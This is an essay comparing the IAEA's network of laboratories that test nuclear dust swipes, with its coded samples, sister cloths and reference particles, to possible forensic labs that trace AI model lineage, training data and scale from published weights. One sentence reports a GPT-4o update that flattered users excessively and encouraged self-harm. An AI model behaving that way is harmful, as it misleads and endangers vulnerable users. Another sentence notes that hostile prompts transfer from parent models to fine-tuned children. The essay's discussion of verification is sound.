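# The IAEA's network of analytical laboratories and blind split samples as a model for AI forensic laboratories

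## Nuclear dust, model weights and the case for outside laboratories

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna, checks whether states keep their nuclear material and technology in peaceful use. It calls these checks safeguards. In one of them, inspectors wipe dust from surfaces at nuclear sites with squares of cotton cloth, and laboratories test the cloths for traces of uranium and plutonium. Most of the laboratories belong to member states or the European Commission. The IAEA sends them the cloths identified by code, with test samples of known composition hidden among the real ones.

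AI has begun to raise a similar problem. A company can publish a model and say little about its training. If governments oblige developers to declare certain training runs, somebody will have to check whether published models came from undeclared runs. The IAEA's network of laboratories is the obvious precedent. How useful it is depends on what inspectors can learn from nuclear dust but not from model weights, and vice versa.

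### How dust can contradict a declaration

All uranium atoms have 92 protons, but different isotopes of uranium have different numbers of neutrons. Uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs, makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. It leaves behind a larger quantity of depleted uranium, which has less than the natural share. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it chemically from the spent fuel. Since the same technology can make reactor fuel or bomb material, inspectors want to know the ratio of the isotopes, which a mass spectrometer measures by sorting atoms by weight.

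Enrichment and reprocessing both release particles. Enrichment plants typically process uranium as uranium hexafluoride gas, and any that leaks reacts with moisture in the air and settles as solid grains. Reprocessing plants cut up and dissolve spent fuel, and often turn the product into powder. The grains are around a micrometre across, they cling to clothing and equipment, and each one keeps the isotopic composition of the batch it came from. Cleaning removes most of the grains but rarely all of them, and the laboratories need very little material. In *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, an IAEA article from October 2022, Wagman quotes an agency analyst who puts the detection limit below one trillionth of a gram.

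The IAEA learned the value of this in Iraq. David Donohue, then head of the agency's clean laboratory, describes the case in *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002). In the summer of 1991, inspectors took samples in and around Iraq's nuclear installations, including swipes of dust from equipment. Analysts found uranium whose isotopic composition matched nothing Iraq had declared. They also found extremely depleted uranium that could only have come from electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that no country was known to still use. After further inspections, Iraq disclosed its enrichment programme. Other samples revealed that Iraq had secretly irradiated uranium and produced very small quantities of plutonium. The uranium was incriminating because it didn't match Iraq's declarations, and the same dust would have been unremarkable if Iraq had declared an electromagnetic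 plant.

The agency's basic method is still accountancy. Inspectors count and measure the nuclear material in a state's accounts and compare the result with the books. This is good at showing that a declaration is correct but much worse at showing that it is complete, because inspectors are counting what the state has put in front of them. States agreed on stronger measures in 1995, and the IAEA introduced environmental sampling as an inspection measure in 1996. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the absence of even minute traces of a material can provide assurance that nobody worked with it in the sampled area.

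Inspectors can also collect soil, water and plants, but usually from some distance away, where the traces are far more dilute. The agency concentrated on swipes because inspectors already had access to the buildings. A cloth ten centimetres square is easier to ship than a kilogram of soil, and an inspector can take several swipes from the same spot, so more than one laboratory can examine it.

Laboratories analyse the cloths in two ways. In bulk analysis they dissolve the whole cloth, add a known amount of a tracer isotope, separate the uranium and plutonium chemically and measure the amount and average isotopic composition of each. This takes three to four weeks per sample on average and works well for detecting very faint traces, such as plutonium in a building whose operator denies ever handling any. In particle analysis they lift single grains off the cloth and measure the isotopes in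 each.

A made-up example shows why the agency wants both bulk and particle analysis. Suppose a cloth from a plant that declares only 4 per cent enriched fuel holds a thousand uranium grains of equal size, 999 at 4 per cent and one at 90 per cent. Bulk analysis would give an average of about 4.09 per cent, which would raise no concern. Particle analysis would show one grain with far higher enrichment than the rest. But a single grain yields few uranium-235 atoms to count, so the uncertainty on its enrichment can be large. Automated searches compensate by covering many particles. The IAEA Bulletin article describes how a run over a few square millimetres can take in several thousand uranium particles.

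### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A large language model is a neural network, a program that predicts the next piece of a text by running the text so far through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the predictions. The long first stage, pretraining, can use trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Anyone who holds the weights can then continue training the model on a much smaller, more specialised set of text. This is called fine-tuning, and it makes the new model a child of the old one. A child can inherit its parent's faults. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts developed on a parent model transfer better to its fine-tuned children than prompts developed on unrelated models.

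*OPEN-1B* (2026) sorts current models into three tiers. Users can reach closed models only through the developer's interface. Anyone can download the final weights of open-weight models, such as those in the Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families. Developers of open-source models also publish the data and the training recipe. An examiner of an open-weight model has all of its final weights, a file of about 15 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights, but often knows little about how it was made.

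Developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because users already have copies.

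Public weights help a forensic laboratory because no government can refuse an inspector access to them and the evidence does not decay. They are harder to put in context, though, because a model file comes only with whatever its publisher chose to write, which may be nothing, whereas a swipe comes from a recorded place for which a state has usually made a declaration. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, had no documented parent model. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in the documentation of sixteen prominent open-weight text, image and video models.

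### What finished weights can reveal

A laboratory may have only a model's weights file and want to know whether the model came from training that somebody should have declared. It would try to establish which earlier models, if any, the model was derived from, what data it was trained on and the rough scale of the training.

There are working methods for tracing a model's ancestry. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a child stays measurably closer to its parent than to a model trained from a different random start. Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool, which compares samples of the weights, on public models whose parentage the publishers' own documents confirm. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models they scored, and raised no false alarm on 107 unrelated pairs. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, separated descendants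 from independent models without error on their benchmarks, and correctly sorted ten public LLaMA-2 checkpoints into three related and seven unrelated ones. These are small tests, and Bin Adil and Aamir ask readers to take their perfect score as "no errors at this scale". Comparing weights also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another's outputs, passing on behaviour without copying any weights.

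An ancestry test provides indirect evidence about undeclared training. If a model descends from one whose pretraining is on record, the most compute-intensive part of its training is accounted for. If it descends from nothing in the reference collection, either it had its own pretraining run or its parent is a model the laboratory has never seen. modelDNA's reference collection holds 37 base models, so the second possibility is realistic.

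Recovering the training data is mostly still a research aim. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixture of data used in fine-tuning. It blends the base and fine-tuned models in varying proportions to imitate the missing intermediate stages, then measures how strongly sample texts from each category would have pushed the model in the direction it actually went. The estimated share of a category was off by 0.046 on average for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, two small older models. Guessing equal shares gives an error of 0.154, so the method removes about a third of that error on GPT-2. The tests used categories such as news topics and review ratings, with fine-tuning sets of 5,000 examples. The examiner needs both the base model and samples from the original source, and the method does not extend to the pretraining data of a large model.

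*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) has the looser goal of selecting, from a large text collection, a substitute dataset that trains a model to nearly the same performance. That may be enough for improving a model, but it is weak evidence of what a model was trained on, since a good substitute need not contain any of the original documents.

The closest parallel to the Iraqi mismatch comes from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which presents a statistical test that queries a model and compares the responses with a record of its training data. The test strongly suggests that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, was trained on a version of its text collection that still contained duplicates, although the documentation says the developers had removed them. The p-value was 10⁻⁶⁰, so chance is not a plausible explanation.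 But the test worked because the developers had published their training data, which anyone hiding a training run will not do.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a language model asked to interpret some weights may name the right dataset because it knows which public datasets are popular. A correct answer alone therefore does not show that the model read anything in the weights. To detect such guessing, an examiner needs test cases in which the obvious guess is wrong.

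Scale is the hardest of the three, yet a duty to declare training would most naturally depend on its size. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution, which is to estimate from a language model's weights how often tokens occurred in its training data. A model keeps a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and the rows of tokens that never occur in training stay at or near their starting values. Those rows provide the zero point, and ordinary tokens, whose frequency one can count in public text, provide the other reference points. The length of any other row then indicates roughly how often its token occurred. In all four models examined, the rows that looked untouched were exactly those of the 13 byte values that valid text can never contain. For Qwen3.8-27B, the frequencies estimated from the weights agreed with an independent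 estimate from public text to within a factor of four.

That is a respectable result, but it concerns shares, not totals. The weights indicate what fraction of the training text a token made up, so Zhang and colleagues give their counts per trillion tokens. To get absolute numbers, they use the 36 trillion tokens that Qwen's developers reported for an earlier generation. An inspector who did the same would be checking a developer's declaration using a figure that also came from a developer.

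Other work estimates the size or duration of training directly, but in narrower settings. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates how many images were used to fine-tune an image generator from the small set of add-on weights that this kind of tuning produces. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) reviews methods that predict a network's accuracy, stage of training and settings from its weights. All these methods learn from large populations of networks whose training is on record, including over 25,000 checkpoints for the image generators. Nobody has thousands of documented frontier models on which to train such methods.

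Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion than the ancestry results suggest. They match the traces that an AI system leaves over its life with the questions an investigator might ask, and conclude that the model itself is often a last resort because no reliable method exists for analysing it. They say that even establishing whether a model is stolen needs new techniques. The disagreement is partly over scope, since they count any functionally identical copy as theft, including one made by distillation. It is also partly over the standard of proof, since a clean score on 120 pairs falls far short of establishing an error rate that an expert could defend in court. They seem too pessimistic about ancestry but about right on data and scale. They advise starting with ordinary documents such as audits and version histories, which is sensible for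 a police force with a warrant, but in a case of undeclared training the suspect holds those documents.

### Who will believe the result

In both fields a finding can amount to an accusation. A grain of weapons-grade uranium on a cloth means either that a state has hidden something or that the sampling or the laboratory went wrong, and the state is likely to insist it was a mistake. According to Donohue's article, contamination, interference and error are permanent hazards. When a result conflicts with a declaration, the IAEA has the laboratory check it again, analyses stored samples or takes new ones. Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool on the premise that a false accusation is worse than a missed detection, so it gives no verdict in doubtful cases. They had in mind a 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group alleged that a Huawei model was derived from one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied it,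 and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

A single laboratory cannot settle such a dispute, even if its result is correct. The accused government can say that a laboratory in a rival country invented the result, and outsiders who cannot repeat the measurement can only rely on their existing loyalties. A company can say much the same when a competitor has examined its model.

The IAEA Bulletin article gives three reasons why the agency turned to outside laboratories: some techniques were too expensive for it to set up, it needed spare capacity for busy periods, and it wanted parallel measurements on separate cloths to raise confidence in the results. Cost and capacity are weaker reasons to use outside laboratories for ancestry tests, at least for now, because modelDNA needs about two minutes on a laptop. The argument for a network of AI laboratories therefore depends heavily on raising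 confidence, and repeating a test isn't enough to do that, because two laboratories that run the same program on the same file will agree even if the program is wrong.

Several questions remain. How does the IAEA keep a laboratory from knowing whose dust it is measuring, and how does it notice when a laboratory's results become unreliable? Did split samples and hidden controls persuade anyone when Russia disputed the findings on the Salisbury poisoning of 2018? Where several parties have examined the same AI model, did they agree because they were right or because they used the same method? And how useful is a blind test when the laboratory can find the sample on the internet, a problem that hardly arises in the nuclear case?

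## The route of one swipe through the IAEA network

Inspectors swipe their own clothes before they collect any samples, as Wagman describes. Uranium grains cling to fabric, and an inspector may have walked through another country's enrichment plant the week before. If an unexpected grain later turns up on a cloth from the inspected plant, analysts can check whether the inspector might have carried it in. During sampling, inspectors work in pairs. One handles the dirty cloths, and the other keeps the equipment clean.

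Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski (2001), in *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, describe a standard kit of seven cotton cloths, each in its own small bag, with larger bags for a second layer of wrapping, labels, two pairs of clean-room gloves, a pen and a collection sheet with instructions. Cotton is suitable because it is tough, easy to process and contains little uranium of its own. By 2017, a kit held six to ten cloths, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*. Technicians pack the kits in a clean room, and inspectors open them only at the spot they are about to sample. Hot cells, the shielded chambers in which operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control, need a different kit of small cellulose wipes in plastic bottles, which is easier to pass in and out and needs less lead shielding for shipping.

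Inspectors follow a sampling plan for each facility and sample the places most likely to hold traces of past or present work. In the early years they took many samples, each from a single point. By 2001 they mostly took composite samples, wiping a larger area for each one, which left the laboratories with fewer samples to analyse. Kuhn and colleagues say that this does not reduce sensitivity. It does make the location of a find less precise, since a particle on a composite cloth could have come from anywhere in the wiped area, and inspectors would have to go back to learn exactly where.

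According to Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample*, the inspectors put the bagged cloths and the paperwork into one large bag. They carry it by hand or send it by secure transport, under seal, to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, south of Vienna. The agency has a clean laboratory there with filtered air and air showers at the entrance.

### What the code hides, and from whom

The kit had an identification number before it left Austria. When the sample returns, the IAEA's Department of Safeguards gives it a new number to protect its identity, according to Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue (1997) in *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*. The old number would not reliably protect the sample's identity, because the plant's staff could have read it off the kit during the visit, and several countries with safeguarded plants also have laboratories in the network.

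The new number hides the country and the facility from the laboratories that do the analysis, but very little else. The laboratories know that the IAEA sent the cloth and what it wants them to measure. The inspected state knows that inspectors took swipes, because its own staff watched. The Department of Safeguards issues the numbers and so keeps the key, which its analysts have as they work. In the system that Kuhn and colleagues describe, one database holds the inspection records, facility details and laboratory results, and analysts can search it by country, type of facility or network laboratory. They need to know where a sample came from, because they cannot compare a result with a declaration without knowing whose declaration it is, so only the measurement is blind.

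It is less clear what identifying information the agency's own laboratory staff see. In Wagman's article, the IAEA relabels the samples before screening them, but her *Life cycle of a sample* lists the screening first. If technicians screen a sample before it is relabelled, they may see its original number, and perhaps the paperwork that travelled in the same bag. The order matters a little because the laboratory in Seibersdorf also does some of the detailed analyses.

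A laboratory might still work out where a swipe came from by analysing its dust. The IAEA began its programme in 1996 by taking a baseline at each facility, a record of the isotopic compositions that the plant's declared work leaves on its surfaces. By June 1997 it had sampled some 700 points in more than 45 enrichment plants and hot-cell complexes. The baseline lets the IAEA recognise a plant's normal dust and notice anything abnormal, and a laboratory may be able to recognise that dust too.

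To do so, it would need to match the patterns to named plants. A network laboratory that has measured coded cloths for twenty years has seen many signatures without being told which plants they came from. It can more easily identify plants in its own country, since national nuclear laboratories often know what those plants process. It may also learn from other laboratories' results. *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples*, a conference abstract from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes results going to the American network of laboratories, which enters them in its own database. Anyone with access to such a database can compare far more samples than one laboratory handles.

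Routine samples are still hard to trace to a particular plant. Many plants make ordinary reactor fuel, and a cloth with grains of that enrichment could have come from any of them. Uranium-236 narrows the list because it forms in reactors, so finding it points to a plant that has handled recycled uranium. An unusual process narrows the list much further. After Iraq disclosed its enrichment programme, a laboratory that found the same extremely depleted uranium again could have identified the likely source without a label. The code therefore hides the origin of ordinary samples better than that of unusual ones, which are the samples states quarrel over.

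Whether this is a serious weakness depends on what the code is for. An honest analyst who expects to find weapons-grade uranium in a particular country may look harder for it there, or accept a doubtful signal too readily, and a little uncertainty about the origin is probably enough to prevent that. Uncertainty also hinders a laboratory that wants to protect its own government, because it would have to guess which cloths came from its own country and would risk falsifying one of the IAEA's test samples of known composition. But a national laboratory recognises its own country's dust best, so the code is weakest against this kind of cheating. The IAEA knows where every sample came from and could avoid sending a state's dust to that state's laboratories, but neither Wagman nor Cooley and colleagues mention such a rule. They do describe the use of more than one laboratory, which is the better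 protection against deliberate falsification.

### Two laboratories, two cloths

In Seibersdorf, staff screen each sample with methods that leave the cloth intact. According to Cooley and colleagues, these include gamma spectrometry, which identifies radioactive isotopes by the energy of their radiation, and X-ray fluorescence, which reveals the elements present. The screening results go to the IAEA's information analysts, who decide what further work the sample needs and assign it to at least two laboratories with specific instructions. The database that stores the results also produces the instruction letters and tracks each analysis's progress, according to Kuhn and Fischer's *Environmental Sampling Information*.

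The "at least two laboratories" that analyse a sample may make different measurements. In the IAEA's usual practice, as described in its 2021 article *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*, particle analysis always takes place, and bulk analysis often runs in parallel at a separate laboratory. On the invented cloth with one weapons-grade grain among a thousand, the particle laboratory might report that grain, while the bulk laboratory would find only a slightly raised average. Both would be right, but the bulk result could not confirm the grain, because ordinary variation in the plant's output could produce the same average. A sample can therefore satisfy the two-laboratory rule when only one laboratory has looked at single particles.

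If the analysts ask two laboratories for particle analysis, each laboratory usually gets its own cloth from the same spot. These sister cloths are similar but not identical. The first wipe picks up most of the loose dust, and later wipes get what remains. The inspector also cannot press equally hard each time, and the dust is not evenly spread.

This hardly matters for common grains. If each cloth holds thousands of grains at 4 per cent, both laboratories will find plenty, even if one finds somewhat more. It matters for rare grains, which are the most likely to contradict a declaration, because one cloth may hold two of them and the other none.

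Suppose that a wall yields an average of 1.5 highly enriched grains per cloth, and that each grain lands on one cloth or another independently of the rest. The number per cloth then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare, independent events occur. For an average of *m*, the chance of getting none at all is e⁻ᵐ, where e is about 2.718. With *m* at 1.5 the chance is 0.223, so about 22 per cent of cloths carry no such grain. Now give one cloth each to two perfect laboratories, which find every highly enriched grain on a cloth and never report one that isn't there. They disagree when one cloth has at least one grain and the other has none, and this can happen in two ways:

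2 × 0.223 × 0.777 ≈ 0.35

So two laboratories that make no mistakes contradict each other in about 35 per cent of cases. Both find the material in about 60 per cent of cases, and both miss it in about 5 per cent.

The average makes a great deal of difference, as the same calculation shows for other values.

| Average number of rare grains per cloth | Chance that a cloth has none | Chance that two perfect laboratories disagree | Chance that all seven cloths in a kit have none |
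|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 48% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.3% | practically zero |

If the cloths carried an average of five grains each, a disagreement would be a good reason to suspect one of the laboratories. At an average of 0.1, it is hardly a reason to suspect either, because the laboratory that found a grain is right and the other had a 90 per cent chance of receiving an empty cloth. The two would agree more often than at 1.5, but mainly because both would usually find nothing, so their agreement would hardly be reassuring. Even if the IAEA analysed all seven cloths, it would miss the material half the time.

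Real laboratories miss some grains, so they disagree more often than perfect ones would. If each finds only half of the rare grains on its cloth, the average number detected falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the rate of disagreement rises from 35 to about 50 per cent. Clumping adds to the problem because grains that arrive in clusters leave more cloths empty than the Poisson formula predicts for the same average. The check swipe of the inspector's clothing can miss grains for the same reasons, so a clean check swipe makes it less likely that the inspector brought the grain along but doesn't rule it out.

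Contamination makes the pattern harder to interpret. If a stray grain from another job gets onto a cloth in one laboratory, that laboratory will report highly enriched uranium and the other will not, which is also what happens with a genuine rare grain. Testing more cloths helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the true average is 1.5 grains per cloth, two further cloths will both be empty only 5 per cent of the time, so two blanks would count fairly heavily against the original finding. If the average is 0.1, both will be empty more than 80 per cent of the time, and two blanks would not settle the question. The analysts have to estimate the true average from the few cloths they have.

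### When a result does not fit the declaration

The laboratories report measurements, and analysts in the Department of Safeguards interpret them against the facility's baseline and the state's declarations. Cooley and colleagues list remeasurement, resampling and further questions to the operator as follow-up steps when these conflict. The agency considers the results alongside the findings of its other checks at the facility.

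Each of these steps addresses a different doubt. Measuring the same material again tests the instrument and the calculation, although bulk analysis may leave only some solution to remeasure. Analysing a sister cloth from the archive in Seibersdorf tests whether the grain got in at one laboratory, subject to the odds above. New swipes test the site, but the operator has had time to clean by then, so finding nothing on a freshly scrubbed wall is poor evidence that the first result was wrong. Questioning the operator may reveal an innocent explanation that the declaration omitted, such as second-hand equipment that arrived with dust from another plant.

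These follow-up steps deal with results that conflict with a declaration. The IAEA's response when two laboratories conflict with each other is harder to establish. Neither Cooley and colleagues nor Kuhn and colleagues describe a procedure for that, such as a vote or a preference for the more sensitive technique. They do describe a database that brings together results from several laboratories and techniques for an analyst to evaluate. Schoeppner, Dabbs and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating environmental sampling data for Safeguards*, write about using several types of data together to confirm that undeclared activities are absent. This suggests that analysts weigh disagreements case by case, perhaps with internal rules that the agency does not publish.

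A majority vote would be a bad rule. With an average of 0.1 grains per cloth, about nine out of ten laboratories that never miss a grain would still report nothing, and they would outvote the one whose cloth held the evidence. But the analysts' discretion is hard to defend to outsiders. A state that disputes a finding can ask why the agency believed the laboratory that found something over the one that didn't, and the answer that the agency's analysts considered everything is unsatisfying, even when true.

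For baseline samples, the IAEA writes an evaluation report on the facility and discusses it with the government concerned. The report contains the measurements, a comparison with the declared operations and any inconsistencies, and the agency may revise it if the state supplies relevant new information. Cooley and colleagues do not mention any right for the state to receive a sister cloth and have it analysed independently, so a government can dispute the interpretation of the measurements but may be unable to check them.

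Even then, the IAEA publishes no verdict on a swipe. State Evaluation Groups, made up of inspectors, analysts and other specialists, review the evaluation reports together with all the other information that the agency holds on a country. The agency publishes its findings on the state as a whole in an annual Safeguards Implementation Report. For 2022, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 74 states. One unusual grain may start a long correspondence, but by itself it is only a small part of such a judgement. The laboratories take no part in the judgement. They report the isotopes in unlabelled grains without accusing anyone, which protects both them and the agency.

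### The queue

More inspections and more locations have meant more swipe samples. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) reports that the number of environmental samples doubled over a decade, from about 300 to about 600 a year. The IAEA's yearly fact sheets show a steep recent rise, from 473 samples in 2021 to 516 in 2022 and 600 in 2023. In 2023 inspectors collected more environmental samples than samples of nuclear material, which had fallen from 705 in 2021 to 565.

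The laboratory in Seibersdorf can take no more than 20 per cent of the environmental samples. In 2021, 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80 per cent of them. The whole network is larger, but many of its members do other work, such as analysing nuclear material or supplying reference materials. If 600 samples a year each go to two laboratories, that makes 1,200 analyses. If 16 outside laboratories still do 80 per cent of those, each has to complete, as a rough estimate, 60 a year, or slightly more than one a week. Sending each sample to two laboratories roughly doubles the load on a network that was already short of capacity.

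Balsley and colleagues report that fully processing a sample took on average one month longer than in 2019, mainly because the network's laboratories could not work faster. Remeasurements and resampling presumably need the same instruments, so the samples with the most unresolved questions add the most work. In its 2024 report to its General Conference, the annual meeting of member states, the IAEA said that a sizeable and growing share of environmental samples had high priority. If that share keeps growing, the other samples wait longer. The agency also reported that timeliness had declined steadily from 2019 to 2022 and had then improved because some important laboratories had increased their throughput. It called this unsustainable and said that there was little spare capacity if the number of samples kept rising.

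The passage on laboratory analysis in the following year's report, the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), gives no sample count or processing time. Elsewhere the agency says that it kept up its evaluation of environmental results at the level needed to meet "increasing demand". The number of qualified laboratories rose from 25 to 26, but that probably did little for the queue of swipes, because the only country new to the list is Canada, whose laboratory had been qualifying a year earlier to analyse nuclear material. In the 2024 report, the agency had noted that none of the qualifications then in progress were for environmental samples, where the network needed capacity most. New laboratories take years to qualify, so the shortage described in 2024 could easily last until the end of the decade.

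## How a laboratory joins the network

Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, took seven years to join the network. The German economics ministry nominated it in 2013, according to the centre's *Nuclear Reference Materials and Analytics*, and the IAEA qualified it in 2020. Jülich was the first member to qualify as a supplier. It supplies reference particles, which are grains of uranium oxide about a micrometre across that it makes from a solution of certified composition. Laboratories that measure single particles need these grains to calibrate their instruments and check their results.

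### Making grains with a known answer

A mass spectrometer's raw reading depends partly on how the operator has set it up, so laboratories correct it by measuring something whose composition they already know. This is fairly easy in bulk analysis, where the swipe ends up as a liquid, because an institute can certify a large batch of uranium solution and share it among many laboratories. A laboratory that measures single grains needs reference grains that are all alike, because otherwise an analyst cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from the instrument or the grain. The grains are also too small to certify one by one. A Jülich particle holds about 3.6 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of material, so it would take nearly 280 million of them to make a milligram.

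According to Savannah River National Laboratory (2023), an American laboratory that later became a supplier too, such particles had long been scarce because they were hard to make reliably. Neumeier, Kegler and colleagues (2021), in *Uranium Oxide-based Microparticulate Reference Materials For Analytical Measurements In Nuclear Safeguards*, trace the effort back 25 years, roughly to the start of the swipe programme.

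Jülich's method starts with certifying the isotopic composition of the uranium solution from which the particles are made. Drying and heating the solution changes its chemistry but not the proportions of its isotopes, so every particle has the same isotopic composition as the solution. *Production of Uranium Oxide-based Reference Microparticles at FZJ* (Neumeier, Kegler and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for particles with a nominal enrichment of 90 per cent. The solution came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Geel, Belgium, where staff had established the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by weighing and the shares of the rarer isotopes by mass spectrometry. The IAEA's laboratory and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States then measured the solution again.

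In Jülich, technicians dilute the solution in equal parts alcohol and water. A syringe pump feeds it through an opening that vibrates about 70,000 times a second, which breaks the jet into droplets of nearly equal size. Each droplet dries to a speck of uranium salt, which a heater at 500°C turns into uranium oxide. The grains collect on a small disc. Technicians shake them off into alcohol with ultrasound and spread them evenly over carbon discs, which are the finished product.

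The concentration of the solution and the frequency of the vibration determine the size of the grains. The IAEA had asked for diameters of about 0.9 and 1.4 micrometres. The first batch measured 0.9 to 1.0 micrometres and the second 1.50 to 1.65, with a wider spread. Neumeier and colleagues consider these sizes within the expected range but say the process needs adjusting for large grains. Because volume grows with the cube of the diameter, a grain of 1.6 micrometres holds about 50 per cent more uranium than one of 1.4. Its enrichment is still correct, since a bigger droplet carries more of the same mixture.

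Researchers at Heidelberg University checked the product with an ion probe, a mass spectrometer that knocks atoms off a grain with a beam of ions. They first scanned whole discs for grains of the wrong enrichment and found none. The average from this quick scan missed the certified value because the readings are sensitive to the instrument's settings. They then measured 20 randomly chosen grains precisely, and the results matched the certified value within the measurement uncertainty. Twenty grains alone would be a weak test for contamination, because if one grain in ten were a stray, a random 20 would all look clean about 12 per cent of the time. The whole-disc scans compensate for this small sample.

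In 2024, Neumeier and colleagues presented reference particles enriched to 50 and 90 per cent, the first highly enriched ones available. For almost three decades after swipe sampling began, laboratories had to look for weapons-grade particles without reference particles of similar enrichment. Jülich plans further batches, including ones at 35 and 75 per cent.

The IAEA also wants reference particles for dating. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, so the amount of thorium in a particle indicates when somebody last purified the uranium. This could show whether a suspicious particle comes from an old, declared campaign or from recent work. The reference particles must contain thorium spread evenly through the uranium oxide. Single particles are too small for Jülich's own instruments to examine their crystal structure, so the researchers tested a powder with 1 per cent thorium. After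 they heated the powder to 700°C, the thorium had entered the crystals, which suggests that uniform particles are feasible.

An error in Geel's certificate would carry over to every grain and every instrument that a laboratory calibrates with those grains, so the laboratories would agree on a wrong answer. The main protection against this is the repeat measurements by the IAEA and Oak Ridge. A network of AI laboratories would run the same risk if all its members tested their methods on one collection of models with documented training.

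### From nomination to qualification

Balsley and colleagues say that a new laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify. Jülich took longer, partly because it had to develop its reference particles first. *Establishing production and provision of microparticle reference materials for particle analysis* (Neumeier, Venchiarutti and colleagues, 2018) describes six years of work on the procedure. The team expected qualification by the end of 2018, but the particles had yet to serve as test samples in an international comparison of laboratories' measurements. That comparison took place in 2019, and the particles became the first commercially available reference material of their kind, certified for both isotopic composition and the amount of uranium per particle. Jülich qualified in 2020.

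Other laboratories' experience suggests that they all join in broadly the same way. A government proposes a laboratory, often through its support programme for IAEA safeguards. The IAEA looks for laboratories that already have suitable buildings, instruments and experience, since creating these from nothing would take far longer. The laboratory and the IAEA agree on a task. The laboratory then has to show that it can do the task by measuring trial samples or, if it wants to be a supplier, by making them for others to measure. The IAEA reviews the results and qualifies the laboratory for that task only.

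The agency also helps candidates qualify. Neumeier and colleagues thank it for procuring key components of Jülich's equipment and for analytical support until the qualification was complete. This help makes sense when suppliers are scarce, but it also gives the agency a stake in the success of a candidate it is examining. Even after qualification, IAEA specialists discussed the measurements of the new 90 per cent particles with Jülich before accepting them.

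A laboratory's qualification can be narrow. Savannah River National Laboratory, for example, qualified in February 2016 to measure plutonium with one type of mass spectrometry. It added two further methods for uranium and plutonium in 2022, and reference particles in 2023. The particles took more than six years of research with two other American laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Los Alamos. Savannah River's *Network of Analytical Laboratories* gives the laboratory's two areas as the analysis of nuclear material and the supply of reference materials. Savannah River therefore makes the particles that other laboratories use to check their analysis of swipes, but is not qualified to analyse swipes itself.

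Pacific Northwest analyses samples for the IAEA and is also qualified to supply it with reference particles. *PNNL Qualified to Produce Microparticles for IAEA* (Brim, 2023) reports that the laboratory has analysed environmental samples for the agency since 1998. It began work on reference particles in 2017, delivered the first set that met the agency's specifications in 2019, and had qualified as a supplier by June 2023. Adding this task took up to six years, even for a laboratory with two decades in the network. Combining the roles is efficient because the laboratory knows what analysts need, but the IAEA should presumably avoid testing Pacific Northwest's analysts with particles made by their own laboratory.

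The University of Western Australia qualified in 2012 to analyse environmental samples. Microscopy Australia, the research organisation to which the facility belongs, says that it is the only university laboratory in the world with this qualification. About nine years later, the university doubled its capacity from 20 to 40 samples a year, or one for every fifteen that inspectors collected in 2023. Balsley and colleagues describe how the IAEA is also asking other members for more capacity. This is likely to be quicker than qualifying a new laboratory.

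| Laboratory | When it qualified | Task |
|---|---|---|
| University of Western Australia | 2012 | Analysis of environmental samples |
| Savannah River (United States) | 2016, extended in 2022 | Analysis of nuclear material |
| Savannah River (United States) | 2023 | Reference particles |
| Jülich (Germany) | 2020 | Reference particles |
| Pacific Northwest (United States) | In the network since at least 1998 | Analysis of environmental samples |
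| Pacific Northwest (United States) | By June 2023 | Reference particles |

### Who belongs and who does not

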